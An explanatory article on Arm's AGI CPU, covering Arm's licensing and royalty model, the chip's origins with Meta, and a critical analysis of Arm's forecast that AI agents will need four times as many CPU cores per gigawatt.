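# Arm's AGI CPU: the chip designer's first data center processor of its own

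## How Arm earned money before it sold chips

On 24 March 2026 the British company Arm announced the Arm AGI CPU, a data center processor that it would sell itself. Arm had designed processors since 1990 but had never before sold finished chips. Arm (2026) named Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, as lead partner and co-developer, and listed OpenAI, Cloudflare and SAP among the other customers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip. Although AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence, here it is part of the brand name of a general-purpose server processor.

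### From instruction set to finished chip

A CPU, or central processing unit, runs a computer's operating system and ordinary programs. It carries out a fixed set of basic commands, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory, which engineers call its instruction set or architecture. Software can run directly on a CPU only if there is a version for that instruction set. Arm's *Form 20-F*, the annual report filed with the US securities regulator, describes the architecture as "essentially a common language for software developers". More than 99 percent of smartphones run on Arm's architecture. Intel and AMD processors use another, x86, which long dominated servers.

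An instruction set is a specification, so someone has to design circuits that carry it out. A core is one complete set of such circuits, able to run a program by itself, and a modern server CPU holds dozens of them or more than a hundred. The cores also need connections to one another and to memory, along with parts for tasks such as regulating voltage. Arm sold designs for most of these components, and chipmakers assembled them into processors (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Some customers took less from Arm, such as Qualcomm, whose architecture licence lets it design its own cores around Arm's instruction set. Others bought a compute subsystem (CSS), a large block of cores and supporting parts that Arm has already joined together and tested.

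A chip designer produces the design for a complete processor, and a foundry, such as TSMC, manufactures it. A server maker, such as Supermicro or Lenovo, mounts the processor on a board with memory, power supply and cooling, and a data center operator buys the servers and runs them. The few largest operators, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, are called hyperscalers. Some companies fill more than one role. Intel manufactures many of its own processors, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft design Arm-based CPUs (Graviton, Axion and Cobalt) for their own data centers. Arm used to be a supplier to chip designers, and with the AGI CPU it also became a chip designer itself.

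### The CPU and the accelerator

In a data center, CPUs run databases and web applications, check who can read each file, and move data between memory, disks and the network. These programs branch constantly, and each step may depend on the result of the previous one. Engineers design CPU cores to run such sequences quickly.

An accelerator is less versatile than a CPU, but it can do thousands of multiplications at the same time. This suits large AI models, because running one consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers. The best-known kind of accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia sells; Google designs its own kind, the TPU. An accelerator still needs a CPU to supply it with data. When someone sends a question to a chatbot, a CPU receives the request, converts the text into numbers and puts it in the queue for an accelerator. The accelerator computes the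 reply, and a CPU converts the result back into text and sends it.

A head node is a CPU server that does this scheduling and data movement for a group of accelerators. Arm's designs were used in head nodes well before Arm had a chip to sell. Nvidia, Amazon and Google all place Arm-based CPUs beside their accelerators, according to Arm's *Form 6-K* (2026), which contains its 6 May letter to shareholders. Each customer designed its own chip, and Arm earned money from it through a licence.

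### Two payments for one design

Arm's licensees pay a fee for access to its designs and later a royalty on each chip they ship that uses them. Quartz (2026) names Nvidia and Apple among the licensees.

The fee can cover one design or a whole library. At the end of March 2026, 56 customers held Arm's broader subscription, Total Access, and 329 held the narrower Flexible Access. When Arm licenses a single existing design, it records the revenue when it delivers the design or when the licence term begins, whichever comes later. When it sells unlimited access to current and future designs, it spreads the revenue over the life of the contract. Licence income therefore fluctuates from quarter to quarter, since signing one large agreement in March rather than April can shift a lot of revenue between quarters.

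Suppose a chip company wants to sell a server processor for $1,000, the round figure that Jason Child, Arm's chief financial officer, used in a simplified example for investors on the day of the launch. The company signs a licence, pays the fee and receives a core design. Over the next couple of years, its engineers build the rest of the processor around the cores and send the plans to a foundry. Arm earns no royalty until the company has paid the foundry for the silicon and sold the finished chip to a server maker. Arm books the royalty in the quarter in which the chip ships. At Child's rate of about 5 percent for a core design, it comes to $50. Neither the server maker nor the data center operator owes Arm anything for that chip.

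Arm estimates each quarter's royalties from past sales, forecasts and market research, then corrects the figure when the licensee reports what it shipped. An audit of the licensee can change it again. Some contracts set a fixed sum per chip instead of a percentage of the price. Some licensees buy out part of their royalties in advance or guarantee a minimum, which Arm treats as part of the fixed price of the contract.

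The advantage of this model is that Arm can earn money from a design for years. It still collects significant royalties on designs more than ten years old, according to the semiconductor newsletter More Than Moore. Each additional chip costs Arm almost nothing, because the licensee pays for manufacturing and carries the risk of unsold stock. In the year to March 2026, Arm's cost of sales was $121 million on revenue of $4.92 billion. Its main expense was engineering. It spent $2.78 billion on research and development, and about 8,000 of its 9,600 employees were engineers. The drawback is that Arm earns only $50 on a $1,000 chip, while Child put the gross profit on a chip that Arm sells itself at about ten times as much.

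### Why newer designs earn more

Arm had already raised its royalty rates before it sold chips. Child said it had "essentially doubled" them between Armv8, the previous generation of its architecture, and Armv9, the current one, and had doubled them again for compute subsystems. In his example, Arm earns about 10 percent for a subsystem, or $100 on the $1,000 chip. If the 5 percent for a core design refers to Armv9, the Armv8 rate would have been about 2.5 percent.

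The case for charging a higher rate for Armv9 is that its cores can do more. Arm added security features, along with instructions that speed up the arithmetic of AI models so that a phone or server can run some of that work on its CPU. Chipmakers can charge more for faster products, and Chris Bergey, who runs Arm's phone and consumer device business, told investors that customers had offered to share some of that gain in return for help reaching the best benchmark scores.

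A compute subsystem earns Arm more because it replaces work that customers would otherwise pay their own engineers to do. A company that licenses separate components has to connect them, check that they work together and adapt the layout to the foundry's manufacturing process. Arm does much of this beforehand for a subsystem. Mohamed Awad, the head of Arm's data center business, said that one customer had saved about 80 person-years of engineering. Another had gone from receiving the subsystem to running Linux on production silicon in less than 18 months, including the time at the foundry. His colleague Drew Henry put the value to customers at hundreds of millions of dollars and said that Arm presents a financial analysis when it asks for the higher rate.

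These figures come from the seller, which did not name the customers, and whether a subsystem is worth the higher royalty depends on the buyer. On Child's numbers, a company that ships a million $1,000 chips pays $50 million more in royalties for a subsystem than for cores alone, which is cheap if the subsystem does save hundreds of millions. At ten million chips the extra royalty is $500 million, and a company with a strong design team might prefer to do the work itself. Enough customers have found subsystems worthwhile for the business to grow quickly. More Than Moore reported that by the April to June quarter of 2025, ten companies held 16 subsystem licences between them, more than double the number of licences a year earlier.

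### One supplier for many rivals

Arm's customers often compete fiercely with one another. The list in Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to March 2026 includes the phone chip makers Qualcomm, MediaTek and Samsung, as well as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, which rent out computing power. Even Intel and AMD are on it. Arm licenses the same design to many of these companies and charges each a fraction of what it would cost to develop the design alone. This business depends on rivals being willing to share a supplier, which was easier for them to accept when Arm had no chip of its own. If Qualcomm took a phone contract from MediaTek, Arm still earned a royalty.

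Arm's neutrality also protected its licensees' information. A licensee that wants designs suited to its future chips has to tell Arm a good deal about them years before they reach the market. Child told investors that Arm's unusually high estimate of the CPU market drew on "visibility into our customers' roadmaps". A chipmaker can accept this when Arm only licenses designs, but it has more reason to worry when Arm may offer a competing processor to the same buyers.

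Arm acknowledges the danger in its annual report, warning that customers who see a conflict of interest might withhold their plans, cooperate less, move to another architecture or go to court. Companies list many possible risks in such reports, so the warning isn't evidence that customers have done any of this. The risk matters more for Arm than for a company with thousands of small buyers, because five customers supplied about 57 percent of Arm's revenue that year. In *Arm Q4 FY 2026*, an analyst's note for the research firm Futurum, Burke (2026) describes the AGI CPU as a move from supplying neutral designs to supplying products.

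Arm's ownership already complicated its neutrality. SoftBank Group, a Japanese technology investment company, bought Arm in September 2016 and kept control when Arm's shares returned to the stock market in September 2023. It owns about 86 percent of Arm, according to EconoTimes' *Hunterbrook Shorts Arm Over SoftBank Revenue and R&D Costs*, so other shareholders have little power to outvote it. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, also became vice chairman of SoftBank Group on 1 December 2026, as announced in TechPowerUp's *Arm CEO Rene Haas Affirms Long-Term Commitment*.

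SoftBank is also a customer, which makes Arm's revenue harder to interpret. In the year to March 2026, $1.5 billion of Arm's $4.92 billion in revenue came from related parties, meaning organizations closely tied to it through ownership or control. Hunterbrook, a firm that has bet against Arm's stock and profits if it falls, estimated that roughly $800 million a year is connected with SoftBank and questioned how well that revenue reflects Arm's business.

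### Revenue and the fiscal calendar

Arm's fiscal year ends on 31 March and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2026 (FY2026) began in April 2025. Arm's forecasts for the AGI CPU all use this calendar. Money forecast for FY2028 is therefore expected between April 2027 and March 2028, a period that starts nine months before calendar year 2028.

| Fiscal year | First month | Last month |
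|---|---|---|
| FY2026 | April 2025 | March 2026 |
| FY2027 | April 2026 | March 2027 |
| FY2028 | April 2027 | March 2028 |
| FY2031 | April 2030 | March 2031 |

The first quarter of Arm's FY2027 covers April to June 2026, and the fourth covers January to March 2027.

In FY2026 Arm's revenue grew by 23 percent to $4,920 million. Royalties brought in $2,613 million, or 53 percent. The remaining $2,307 million, which Arm reports as "license and other revenue", came mostly from licences, with the rest from services, software tools and support. Arm announced the AGI CPU one week before the year ended, so these figures cover only the licensing business. Child did not expect material revenue from the chip until FY2028, which starts in April 2027.

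## 2019 to early 2026: from processor designs to a finished chip

Arm launched its first core designs made specifically for data centers in 2019, under the name Neoverse. Before that, a company that wanted to build an Arm-based server processor got little help from Arm. Awad told Arm's investors in March 2026 that Arm would hand over "a big document and a phone number". He was exaggerating a little, since Arm had long licensed core designs for phones, but a server processor needs dozens of fast cores that share memory without slowing one another down, and the customer had to work out most of that alone. Haas credits SoftBank's 2016 purchase of Arm with making Neoverse possible, because Arm could then invest in new markets as a private company.

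Amazon's cloud division was the first large operator to build on Arm's server designs, with its Graviton processors. Google followed with Axion and Microsoft with Cobalt. By March 2026, data centers had received more than 1.25 billion Neoverse cores, according to Arm. Graviton also encouraged companies to make Arm versions of their programs, which few would do for servers they could not easily buy or rent. In Thompson's *An Interview with Arm CEO Rene Haas About Selling Chips*, published by the newsletter Stratechery, Haas said that Amazon's chip greatly sped up this work. Red Hat, which supplies Linux to businesses, also sped it up by releasing a production version for Arm in about 2018 or 2019.

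### How much work each step left for the customer

Neoverse customers still had to turn the cores into a working processor. Arm took over much of this work in 2023, when it launched compute subsystems. It had a head start because it already had to connect large numbers of cores to check its own designs. Haas said that nobody else could join 128 Arm cores with a network and get better performance. On a July 2025 call reported by Design & Reuse, he said customers were also asking for "a better starting point" because chips had become so complex and took so long to develop.

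Haas told Thompson that a subsystem contains about 95 percent of the designs that go into a processor. The customer adds the memory controllers and the connections to accelerators, storage and the network, then has the chip made. Because so much of the design was already done, one customer saved 80 person-years and another had working silicon in under 18 months.

| What Arm supplies for servers | Available from | What the customer still does |
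|---|---|---|
| Instruction set and documentation | Before 2019 | Designs the processor and arranges manufacturing |
| Neoverse core designs | 2019 | Connects and tests the cores, completes the chip and arranges manufacturing |
| Compute subsystem | 2023 | Adds memory controllers and external connections, and arranges manufacturing |
| AGI CPU | 2026 | Buys memory and servers to use with the chip |

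A finished chip was the obvious next product after subsystems. The AGI CPU uses the standard Neoverse V3 subsystem, which Microsoft also uses in its Cobalt 200. In a July 2025 interview with Cherney and Bajwa of Reuters, Haas called finished chips the "physical embodiment" of a subsystem. Arm kept its earlier products. In *Announcing Arm AGI CPU*, Awad wrote that the subsystem line would continue alongside the chips, so customers can still choose how much of the work to do themselves.

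Having 95 percent of the designs still left Arm with more than 5 percent of the work, and most of it was new to the company. With the AGI CPU, Arm has to deal with unsold stock, returned parts and failures in customers' data centers, which it used to leave to its licensees. Haas, who spent most of his earlier career at chip companies, told Thompson that "doing chips is a whole different deal".

### Why Meta asked for a chip

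Paul Saab, a long-serving infrastructure engineer at Meta, said at Arm's launch event that Meta first tried Arm servers in about 2014 and 2015, to run the PHP code behind its websites. The software worked well, but the hardware Meta needed disappeared from the market and Meta's engineers deleted the Arm code. After the pandemic, Saab decided to try again without asking his boss, and obtained eight Arm machines. Five engineers got Meta's software running on Arm in about 90 days, finishing in 2022, but Saab said Meta then had no chips to buy.

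Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, said at the same event that Meta had surveyed the market before it began talks with Arm. He said the processors that were fast enough used too much power, and those that met the power target were too slow. By his account, the talks began about two to two and a half years before the event, between late 2023 and early 2024. He described the chip as "two years, three years in the making".

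Arm was trying to win Meta as a customer at the time. Awad told Arm's investors that the other hyperscalers already had Arm programs, so his team was working out how to bring in the next one. Arm offered Meta core designs and then a subsystem. He said Meta liked them but replied that it was "not in a position to go off and build a CPU".

Meta was able to design chips, since it already designs its own AI accelerators, called MTIA. Haas told Thompson that Meta had many people working on MTIA and other projects, and had probably decided it was better for Arm to finish the CPU. A company gains little from building its own processor if it could buy a similar one. Meta also agreed that Arm could sell the chip to others.

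Haas told investors that customers had "pulled" Arm into the business, and told Thompson that Arm entered it because Meta asked. The accounts from Meta partly support this, but Arm had been pursuing Meta, and Haas admitted that Arm was already "musing" about whether to make chips. Meta also had other possible suppliers. Qualcomm was discussing an Arm-based data center CPU with Meta, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Arm recruits from customers as it plans to sell its own chips* (2025). Saab said that Meta had obtained production-worthy Arm systems about two and a half years after the 2022 port, which would be around 2025, before the AGI CPU was available.

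### Hiring, acquisitions and laboratories

Arm started looking for people with chip experience well before the launch. In November 2024, a recruiter working for Arm wrote to an executive at an Arm licensee about Arm's move to "also selling its own silicon", with a focus on AI in data centers, according to a copy of the message seen by Reuters. Two industry sources said Arm's recruiters had contacted other chip designers in Silicon Valley for the same purpose. Arm was reported in August 2025 to have hired Rami Sinno, who had helped develop Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia accelerators (Wang, *Arm reportedly hires Amazon AI exec to advance chip ambition*).

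Arm also looked for technology it lacked. By April 2025 it had tried to acquire the British company Alphawave, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Arm recently sought to acquire Alphawave for AI chip tech, sources say*. Alphawave designs SerDes, circuits that move data in and out of a chip at high speed. Arm had no SerDes of its own, and a compute subsystem does not include fast external connections.

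In November 2025 Arm announced plans to buy DreamBig Semiconductor. Haas said in Arm's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that DreamBig's Ethernet and RDMA networking technology would broaden what Arm could offer data centers. RDMA lets one computer read another's memory without involving the other's CPU. The deal probably came too late to affect the first AGI CPU, which customers were already testing less than five months later, so it is better evidence of Arm's later plans.

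The costs showed up in Arm's accounts before Arm had a chip to announce. *Message from Arm CEO* (Haas, 2026) reports that research and development spending rose 42.6 percent to $1.91 billion in the year to March 2026, while revenue grew 23 percent. (The spending figure is adjusted, so it is lower than the $2.78 billion in Arm's annual report.) Arm employed an average of 9,024 people that year, about 1,350 more than the year before. Haas said that investors had kept asking why Arm was adding so many people, and that the launch was the answer.

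It was only part of the answer, because Arm was also developing new cores and subsystems. Child told investors that Lumex, a smartphone subsystem Arm announced in September 2025, had taken about 1,000 person-years over four years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Arm has not published a separate figure for the AGI CPU.

CNBC reported that Arm spent $71 million and about 18 months on laboratories in Austin, Texas, an expense directly related to making chips. When the first samples of a processor come back from the foundry, engineers have to power them on, run software and look for faults. A company that only licenses designs can leave much of this to its customers. The $71 million is less than 4 percent of one year's adjusted research spending, so the engineers must have cost far more than the laboratories.

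### The separate project for SoftBank

Arm says SoftBank pays it for technology licences and design work under a contract unrelated to the AGI CPU. Child described the design work as "kind of a funded R&D model", with a lower margin than ordinary licensing. The payments rose from $126 million in the quarter from April to June 2025 to about $178 million in the next quarter and about $200 million in the one after that. They were $209 million in the quarter from July to September 2026, according to AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings*.

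When an analyst brought up this money at the March 2026 launch, Child said the work was meant to address possible demand for accelerators from Stargate, the $500 billion AI data center plan that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced in January 2025. He told Arm's investors that the payments were separate from the new chip and that he had no update on the project. His account fits a February 2025 report by J.P. Morgan analyst Harlan Sur, who wrote that the chip company Broadcom had won a contract for an AI chip that Arm and SoftBank were developing for SoftBank's data centers.

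The people and technology are harder to assign to one project or the other, even if the contracts are separate. Sinno's experience is with accelerators, so his hiring fits the SoftBank project at least as well as the AGI CPU. DreamBig's networking technology could serve either. Some of what outsiders saw as preparation for a CPU may therefore have been for an accelerator.

There is also little evidence in these sources that Ampere, a designer of Arm-based server processors bought by SoftBank, contributed to the AGI CPU. Bajwa (2025), in *Arm secures Meta as first customer for ambitious new chip project*, summarized a Financial Times report that SoftBank was close to buying Ampere for $6.5 billion and that the deal was considered essential to Arm's own chip. Ampere already sold the kind of product Arm was planning, so it would have been an obvious source of experience, but the buyer was SoftBank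 rather than Arm. In Arm's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Child mentioned Ampere only as part of SoftBank's own AI computing strategy, and Haas did not mention it when he told Thompson how the AGI CPU came about.

### What Arm said before the launch

Arm's plans first became public through a lawsuit. In December 2024, during a trial over Qualcomm's licences, lawyers asked Haas about a proposal to Arm's board to make chips. He played down the internal documents as long-term brainstorming and said, "We don't build chips." That was literally true, because Arm had no chip to sell, but the recruiter had sent the message about "selling its own silicon" several weeks earlier.

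The Financial Times reported the project in February 2025. According to Bajwa's summary, Arm had secured Meta as one of the first customers for a data center CPU, would outsource production to a manufacturer such as TSMC, and could unveil the chip as early as that summer. Arm declined to comment. The report correctly identified the customer and the type of chip, but its suggested unveiling date was about nine months too early.

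It is also hard to reconcile with Haas's later account. He told Thompson that Arm and Meta were still discussing in mid-2025 whether Meta would license a subsystem or Arm would build the chip, and that Arm agreed to build it "somewhere in the 2025-ish timeframe". If the decision came in mid-2025, Arm finished the design and got samples to customers in about nine months. Awad had called less than 18 months almost unheard of, even for a customer that already had the subsystem. The recruiter's message and Janardhan's dates also suggest an earlier start. Most likely the companies were working towards a chip in 2024 and settled the final arrangement in 2025, though neither has published a full timeline.

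From July 2025 Arm spoke more openly about making its own chips, but only as a possibility. Haas told Cherney and Bajwa that Arm was deciding to invest more heavily in possibly building chiplets or complete products, but gave no date. In October Arm announced a partnership with Meta on AI computing. On the November call, Haas said the partnership covered everything from wearable devices to data centers, but didn't mention a jointly developed CPU. He said Arm was continuing "to explore the possibility" of complete chips.

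Child was more specific on that call, saying Arm would announce a chip only after it had sent a finished design to the foundry, received samples and obtained orders that customers could not cancel. At the March launch, Awad confirmed that customers had samples. An analyst asked whether customers' commitments included minimum volumes or fixed prices, and Haas replied only that Arm had high confidence in its forecast. His answer leaves some doubt about how firm the orders were at that point.

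On a call with investors on 4 February 2026, seven weeks before the launch, Child still referred to Arm's "exploration into chiplets and complete SoCs" (complete chips). He asked analysts not to press him about an event on 24 March. Haas said data centers would need more CPUs because AI agents run continuously and have to coordinate with one another, which is work for a CPU. He said operators would therefore want processors with more cores that used less power. He pointed out that Amazon had doubled the number of cores in its newest Graviton to 192, and that Nvidia had gone from 72 to 88.

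Agents became Arm's main argument for the AGI CPU, but they do not seem to have been the original reason for building it. Haas said in March that customers had pulled Arm towards making a chip "even before the agentic stuff took off". According to Janardhan, Meta had wanted more cores per watt without a loss of performance.

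## March 2026: the argument that AI agents need more CPUs

Before Haas showed the AGI CPU at the March launch, he argued that AI agents would make data centers need about four times as many CPU cores as they had. He started with an ordinary web search, which runs entirely on CPUs. With a chatbot, accelerators generate the answers and CPUs do the rest. For data centers that mostly serve chatbots, Arm estimates about 30 million CPU cores per gigawatt of electrical power. A gigawatt is roughly ten times what the Californian city of Palo Alto uses, according to Janardhan.

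An agent gets a job, such as running a payroll, instead of a question, and works through many steps to finish it. Agents send requests faster than people can, and they run day and night. Haas said this raises the number of tokens (words or parts of words that a model reads or writes) per person at least 15-fold. He said the CPUs then fall behind, and expensive accelerators have to wait for them. One slide in Arm's *CEO Keynote* shows a CPU at full load, 28 requests in a queue and two idle GPUs. Haas said data centers would need 120 million cores per gigawatt. Data centers are already short of power, so he said those cores would have to be efficient, and Arm's designs began in battery-powered devices.

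To show that agents had taken off, Haas used a chart comparing GitHub stars for OpenClaw, a popular agent program, with those for Linux and Kubernetes. Developers give stars to projects they want to follow, so the chart measures interest better than it measures CPU load.

Data centers need more CPU cores per gigawatt only if agents give CPUs more work for each second of accelerator time. The 15-fold rise in tokens therefore does not by itself explain the fourfold rise in cores. If agents only sent more requests of the same kind, operators would need more accelerators and CPUs in the same proportion, and would build more data centers with the same 30 million cores per gigawatt.

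### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges the wrong tax, and to fix it.

| Step | Where most of the work runs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the request | CPU | A program checks the developer's access, collects the bug report and puts the request in a queue |
| Plan | Accelerator | The model reads the report, writes a plan and asks for a search of the code |
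| Search | CPU | A program opens an isolated copy of the project and looks for the tax calculation |
| Write a fix | Accelerator | The model reads the search results and writes new code |
| Run the tests | CPU | A program applies the change, builds the shop's software and tests it |
| Revise | Accelerator | The model reads the error from a failed test and writes a second version |
| Finish | CPU | A program repeats the tests, saves the change and notifies the developer |

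The model cannot run a test itself, so it writes a command as text, and an ordinary program on a CPU carries it out. This is a tool call, and an agent may make dozens of them to fix one bug. Between steps, CPUs also schedule the next request and move its data.

While the tests run, the accelerator has nothing to do for this agent, so the operator uses it for other agents. If there are too few CPU cores, the tests queue up, more agents wait for results, and the accelerator eventually runs out of requests, which is the situation shown on Haas's slide.

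In GamesBeat's *Arm unleashes new agentic AI designs*, Ami Badani, Arm's head of marketing, said that tool calls, database access, retrieval and the coordination of other agents all happen on the CPU. Her list fits the CPU steps in the table, but planning and writing code still run on the accelerator. Arm's press release also includes reasoning among the jobs that need more CPUs, although a model reasons by generating tokens, which is mostly accelerator work.

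Agents can use CPUs in several parts of a data center. In the launch-day press session published by Arm (2026), Awad described a head node in the same server as its accelerators, and a dense rack of CPUs next to them that runs the agents' workflows. He also expected more work for the control plane, the systems that manage a data center's applications and network. If the bug-fixing agent queries a customer database in a different data center, it adds to the demand for CPUs there too. Haas's estimate covers the CPUs in the AI data center, both in head nodes and in separate racks.

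### Generating and distributing tokens

Haas said that accelerators generate tokens and CPUs distribute them. When an analyst asked how the AGI CPU compared with an LPU, a type of accelerator designed to run finished models, Haas answered that the two did very different work. By distribution he means managing, scheduling and coordinating the tokens, which he told Thompson is "a CPU task purely". In the keynote he compared the accelerator's output to a truckload of dirt and the CPUs to the machines that move it. He also told Arm's investors that better distribution lets accelerators generate more tokens, which creates more work for CPUs.

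The distinction is useful, but "distribution" suggests that the CPU mainly delivers text, which is a small part of its job. A thousand tokens of English take up only a few kilobytes. The number of tokens is also a poor guide to the number of cores needed. In the bug fix, most of the CPU's work comes from building and testing the software, which the model may start with only twenty tokens. A model can also write thousands of tokens of reasoning that require almost no CPU work.

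Haas told Thompson that he expects each core to run its own agent or job, finish the work and go to sleep. If so, an operator wants many efficient cores. Thompson objected that accelerators are the largest cost in a big AI data center, so a CPU's ability to keep them busy might matter more than the power it uses. Haas said both mattered. He said Nvidia had designed its Vera CPU to feed its Rubin accelerators through a very fast connection, but that data centers also have room for air-cooled racks of general-purpose CPUs.

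Thompson's objection is strongest for head nodes, where a CPU that uses an extra 50 watts is probably worth it if it stops several accelerators from idling. The objection is weaker for a rack that runs thousands of separate software tests, because one slow test delays only one agent and the accelerators can work for the others. Arm wants to sell the AGI CPU for both jobs, but its efficiency argument is stronger for the second.

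### From 30 million to 120 million cores

Haas gave both core counts without showing how Arm had calculated them. He thought 120 million might be "a little bit light". In its press release, Arm says that data centers will need more than four times the current CPU capacity per gigawatt, with a footnote that reads "Based on estimates". Arm sells CPUs, so it benefits if customers believe these estimates.

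If a one-gigawatt data center used AGI CPUs, the forecast increase in cores would raise their share of its power from about 7 percent to 26 percent. Each chip has up to 136 cores and a rated power of 300 watts, or about 2.2 watts per core. At 136 cores per chip, 30 million cores would require about 220,000 chips and 66 megawatts, while 120 million would require about 880,000 chips and 265 megawatts.

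The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt supports 500,000 to 600,000 accelerators. On that estimate, each accelerator now has 50 to 60 CPU cores and would have 200 to 240 with the additional CPUs. Measured in Arm's chips, that is an increase from less than half a CPU per accelerator to roughly one and a half. The real ratio would be a little higher, because the additional CPUs would use about 200 megawatts, leaving power for fewer accelerators.

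Haas presented the AGI CPU as a way to fit four times the cores into the same power envelope, but its efficiency would offset only part of the extra power those cores need. If x86 chips use twice as much power per core, as Haas said, 30 million x86 cores need 132 megawatts. Replacing them with 120 million Arm cores would still double CPU power use.

The 265 megawatts also cover only the processors, not the memory, network equipment and fans. Arm's air-cooled rack holds 8,160 cores and is rated at 36 kilowatts, so 120 million cores would fill about 14,700 racks rated at a combined 529 megawatts, more than half the gigawatt. Actual use would probably be lower, since a rack's rating is the most it should draw. Awad said that a liquid-cooled rack rated at 200 kilowatts would consume only about 100. Its 336 processors alone would use almost exactly that much at 300 watts each, so his figure seems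 to leave out everything else in the rack.

A journalist questioned the 300-watt figure, pointing out that Arm's product brief listed up to 420 watts. Awad replied, according to Arm's transcript, that this might be a typo and that the chip "certainly doesn't go that high". At 420 watts, the processors alone would need 371 megawatts.

### The $10 billion saving

Arm also said its chip could save up to $10 billion in capital spending per gigawatt compared with x86. When asked at the investor session where the savings would come from, Haas declined to give the whole formula but named its main inputs: about $50 billion of spending on a one-gigawatt data center, growth from 30 million to 120 million cores, and about half the power of x86. He first gave the result as $20 billion, then said he thought it was $10 billion.

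Most of the saving has to come from needing less data center, rather than from cheaper processors. Henry told investors that comparable x86 chips cost just under $2,000 each, so 880,000 of them would cost less than $1.8 billion.

Arm's formula isn't public, so this is a reconstruction from Haas's inputs. If x86 chips use twice the power, 120 million x86 cores need 529 megawatts and the same number of Arm cores need half that, saving 265 megawatts. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the saving is worth about $13 billion. Counting only the 90 million additional cores reduces the saving to 199 megawatts, worth $9.9 billion. This is very close to Arm's figure and Arm may have calculated it this way, but other assumptions also give about $10 billion.

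| Assumption in the reconstruction | Power saved | Value at $50 million per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| x86 uses twice the power, all 120 million cores | 265 MW | $13.2 billion |
| x86 uses twice the power, only the 90 million extra cores | 199 MW | $9.9 billion |
| Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P at 500 watts, all cores | 204 MW | $10.2 billion |
| Intel's 144-core Sierra Forest at 330 watts, all cores | 10 MW | $0.5 billion |
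| Rated power of the racks in Arm's own x86 comparison, all cores | 463 MW | $23.2 billion |

The two Intel rows use power ratings from The Next Platform, equivalent to 3.9 and 2.3 watts per core. Haas's "half" is roughly right for the first chip and far off for the second, Sierra Forest. But Sierra Forest has simpler cores, and The Next Platform expects Arm's to be a lot faster, so a customer might need more Intel cores for the same work. The last row is based on Arm's slides, which attribute the saving to "more than 2x performance per rack". The slides compare 8,160 Arm cores in a 36-kilowatt rack with 4,352 x86 cores.

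The price of $50 million per megawatt is harder to defend than the power figures. It is an average for a whole AI data center, presumably including the accelerators. An operator who needs 200 more megawatts for CPUs has to pay for buildings, power supply and cooling, but not for more accelerators. If that infrastructure costs only half as much per megawatt, the saving falls by half. An operator with a fixed power supply might instead use the 200 megawatts for accelerators. The extra computing could be very valuable, but capital spending would rise.

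### How much of an agent's work runs on CPUs

Independent measurements can test whether agents use more CPU time for each second of accelerator time. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) covers tests of five kinds of agent on two machines. The first had a 64-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU. The second had Nvidia's 72-core Grace, an Arm-based CPU, and a faster H200 GPU. The researchers ran each workload five times and recorded how long each stage took. On the second machine they also measured dynamic energy, the energy a chip uses beyond its idle draw.

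| Agent's job | Tool | Tool's share of time, first machine | Tool's share of time, second machine | CPU's share of dynamic energy, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from documents | Search of 115 GB of text | 81–83% | Up to 89% | 61% |
| Chemistry with large molecules | Calculation of molecular shapes | 85% | 88% | 35–60% |
| Research on the web | Summaries of web pages | 48–55% | 40–45% | 42–57% |
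| Write code | Running commands and programs | 25–38% | Up to 65% | 10–33% |
| Solve math problems | Online calculator | About 12% | About 23% | 11–18% |

The coding agent is closest to the bug fix. Running its programs took between a quarter and two thirds of the total time, though the model still took most of the time on the first machine. The math agent used the CPU much less because it sent its calculations to an outside service and waited. Average CPU demand therefore depends heavily on which agents people use.

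Suppose that an accelerator can serve 60 agents at once and that each running tool occupies one core. If agents spend 25 percent of their time on tools, 20 agents will be using tools while 60 use the accelerator, which requires 20 cores. At 65 percent, the operator needs about 111 cores. This example is simplified, but it shows that the range for coding alone could change the number of cores needed per accelerator more than fivefold. A fourfold increase is plausible for some mixes of work but too high for others.

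The energy figures look different because a busy accelerator uses a lot of power. For the coding agent, the CPU used 10 to 16 percent of the energy with up to eight requests at a time, and 33 percent with 128. Haas's forecast implies that CPUs would use about 26 percent of a data center's power, which is within this range. The comparison is rough because the study left out idle power, and an AI data center also trains models and answers ordinary chatbot questions.

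Some features of the study favor the CPU. Two of its five authors work at Intel, which sells CPUs. The team used models with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and a larger model would normally spend longer on the accelerator. The team also summarized web pages with a conventional CPU program instead of a language model, and used exact document search instead of faster approximate methods. Model size may matter less for document search. Raj and colleagues cite an experiment by Quinn and colleagues in which exact search took more than 75 percent of the time even with a 70-billion-parameter model.

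Faster accelerators, by contrast, increase the share of an agent's time that tools take. If tools take 40 percent of the time and the accelerator becomes twice as fast, their share rises to 57 percent. The coding results show this shift, with the tool's share reaching 65 percent on the machine with the better GPU. This may be the best argument for Haas's forecast, because it requires no change in what agents do. But when tools took up most of the time, the machine with the cheaper GPU finished about as quickly as the other, so a buyer might save money on accelerators instead of adding CPUs.

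Raj and colleagues also reproduced the queueing shown on Haas's slide. When they doubled the number of simultaneous coding requests from 64 to 128, both machines had more jobs than cores. The average tool command took 53 percent longer on the Intel machine and 94 percent longer on the Grace machine. The model's responses, which ran on the GPUs, slowed by only 18 percent and 6 percent, respectively.

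Better scheduling relieved much of the pressure on the CPU. The team cut the number of web research requests the second machine handled at once from 256 to 64, so fewer jobs competed for its cores. At 13 new requests per second, the same hardware completed 1.7 times as much work, and the typical request finished 1.6 times as fast. An operator with a badly tuned system could get a similar gain without buying more CPUs. A well-run data center would gain less, because the baseline was set to keep the GPU busy and had badly overloaded the CPU.

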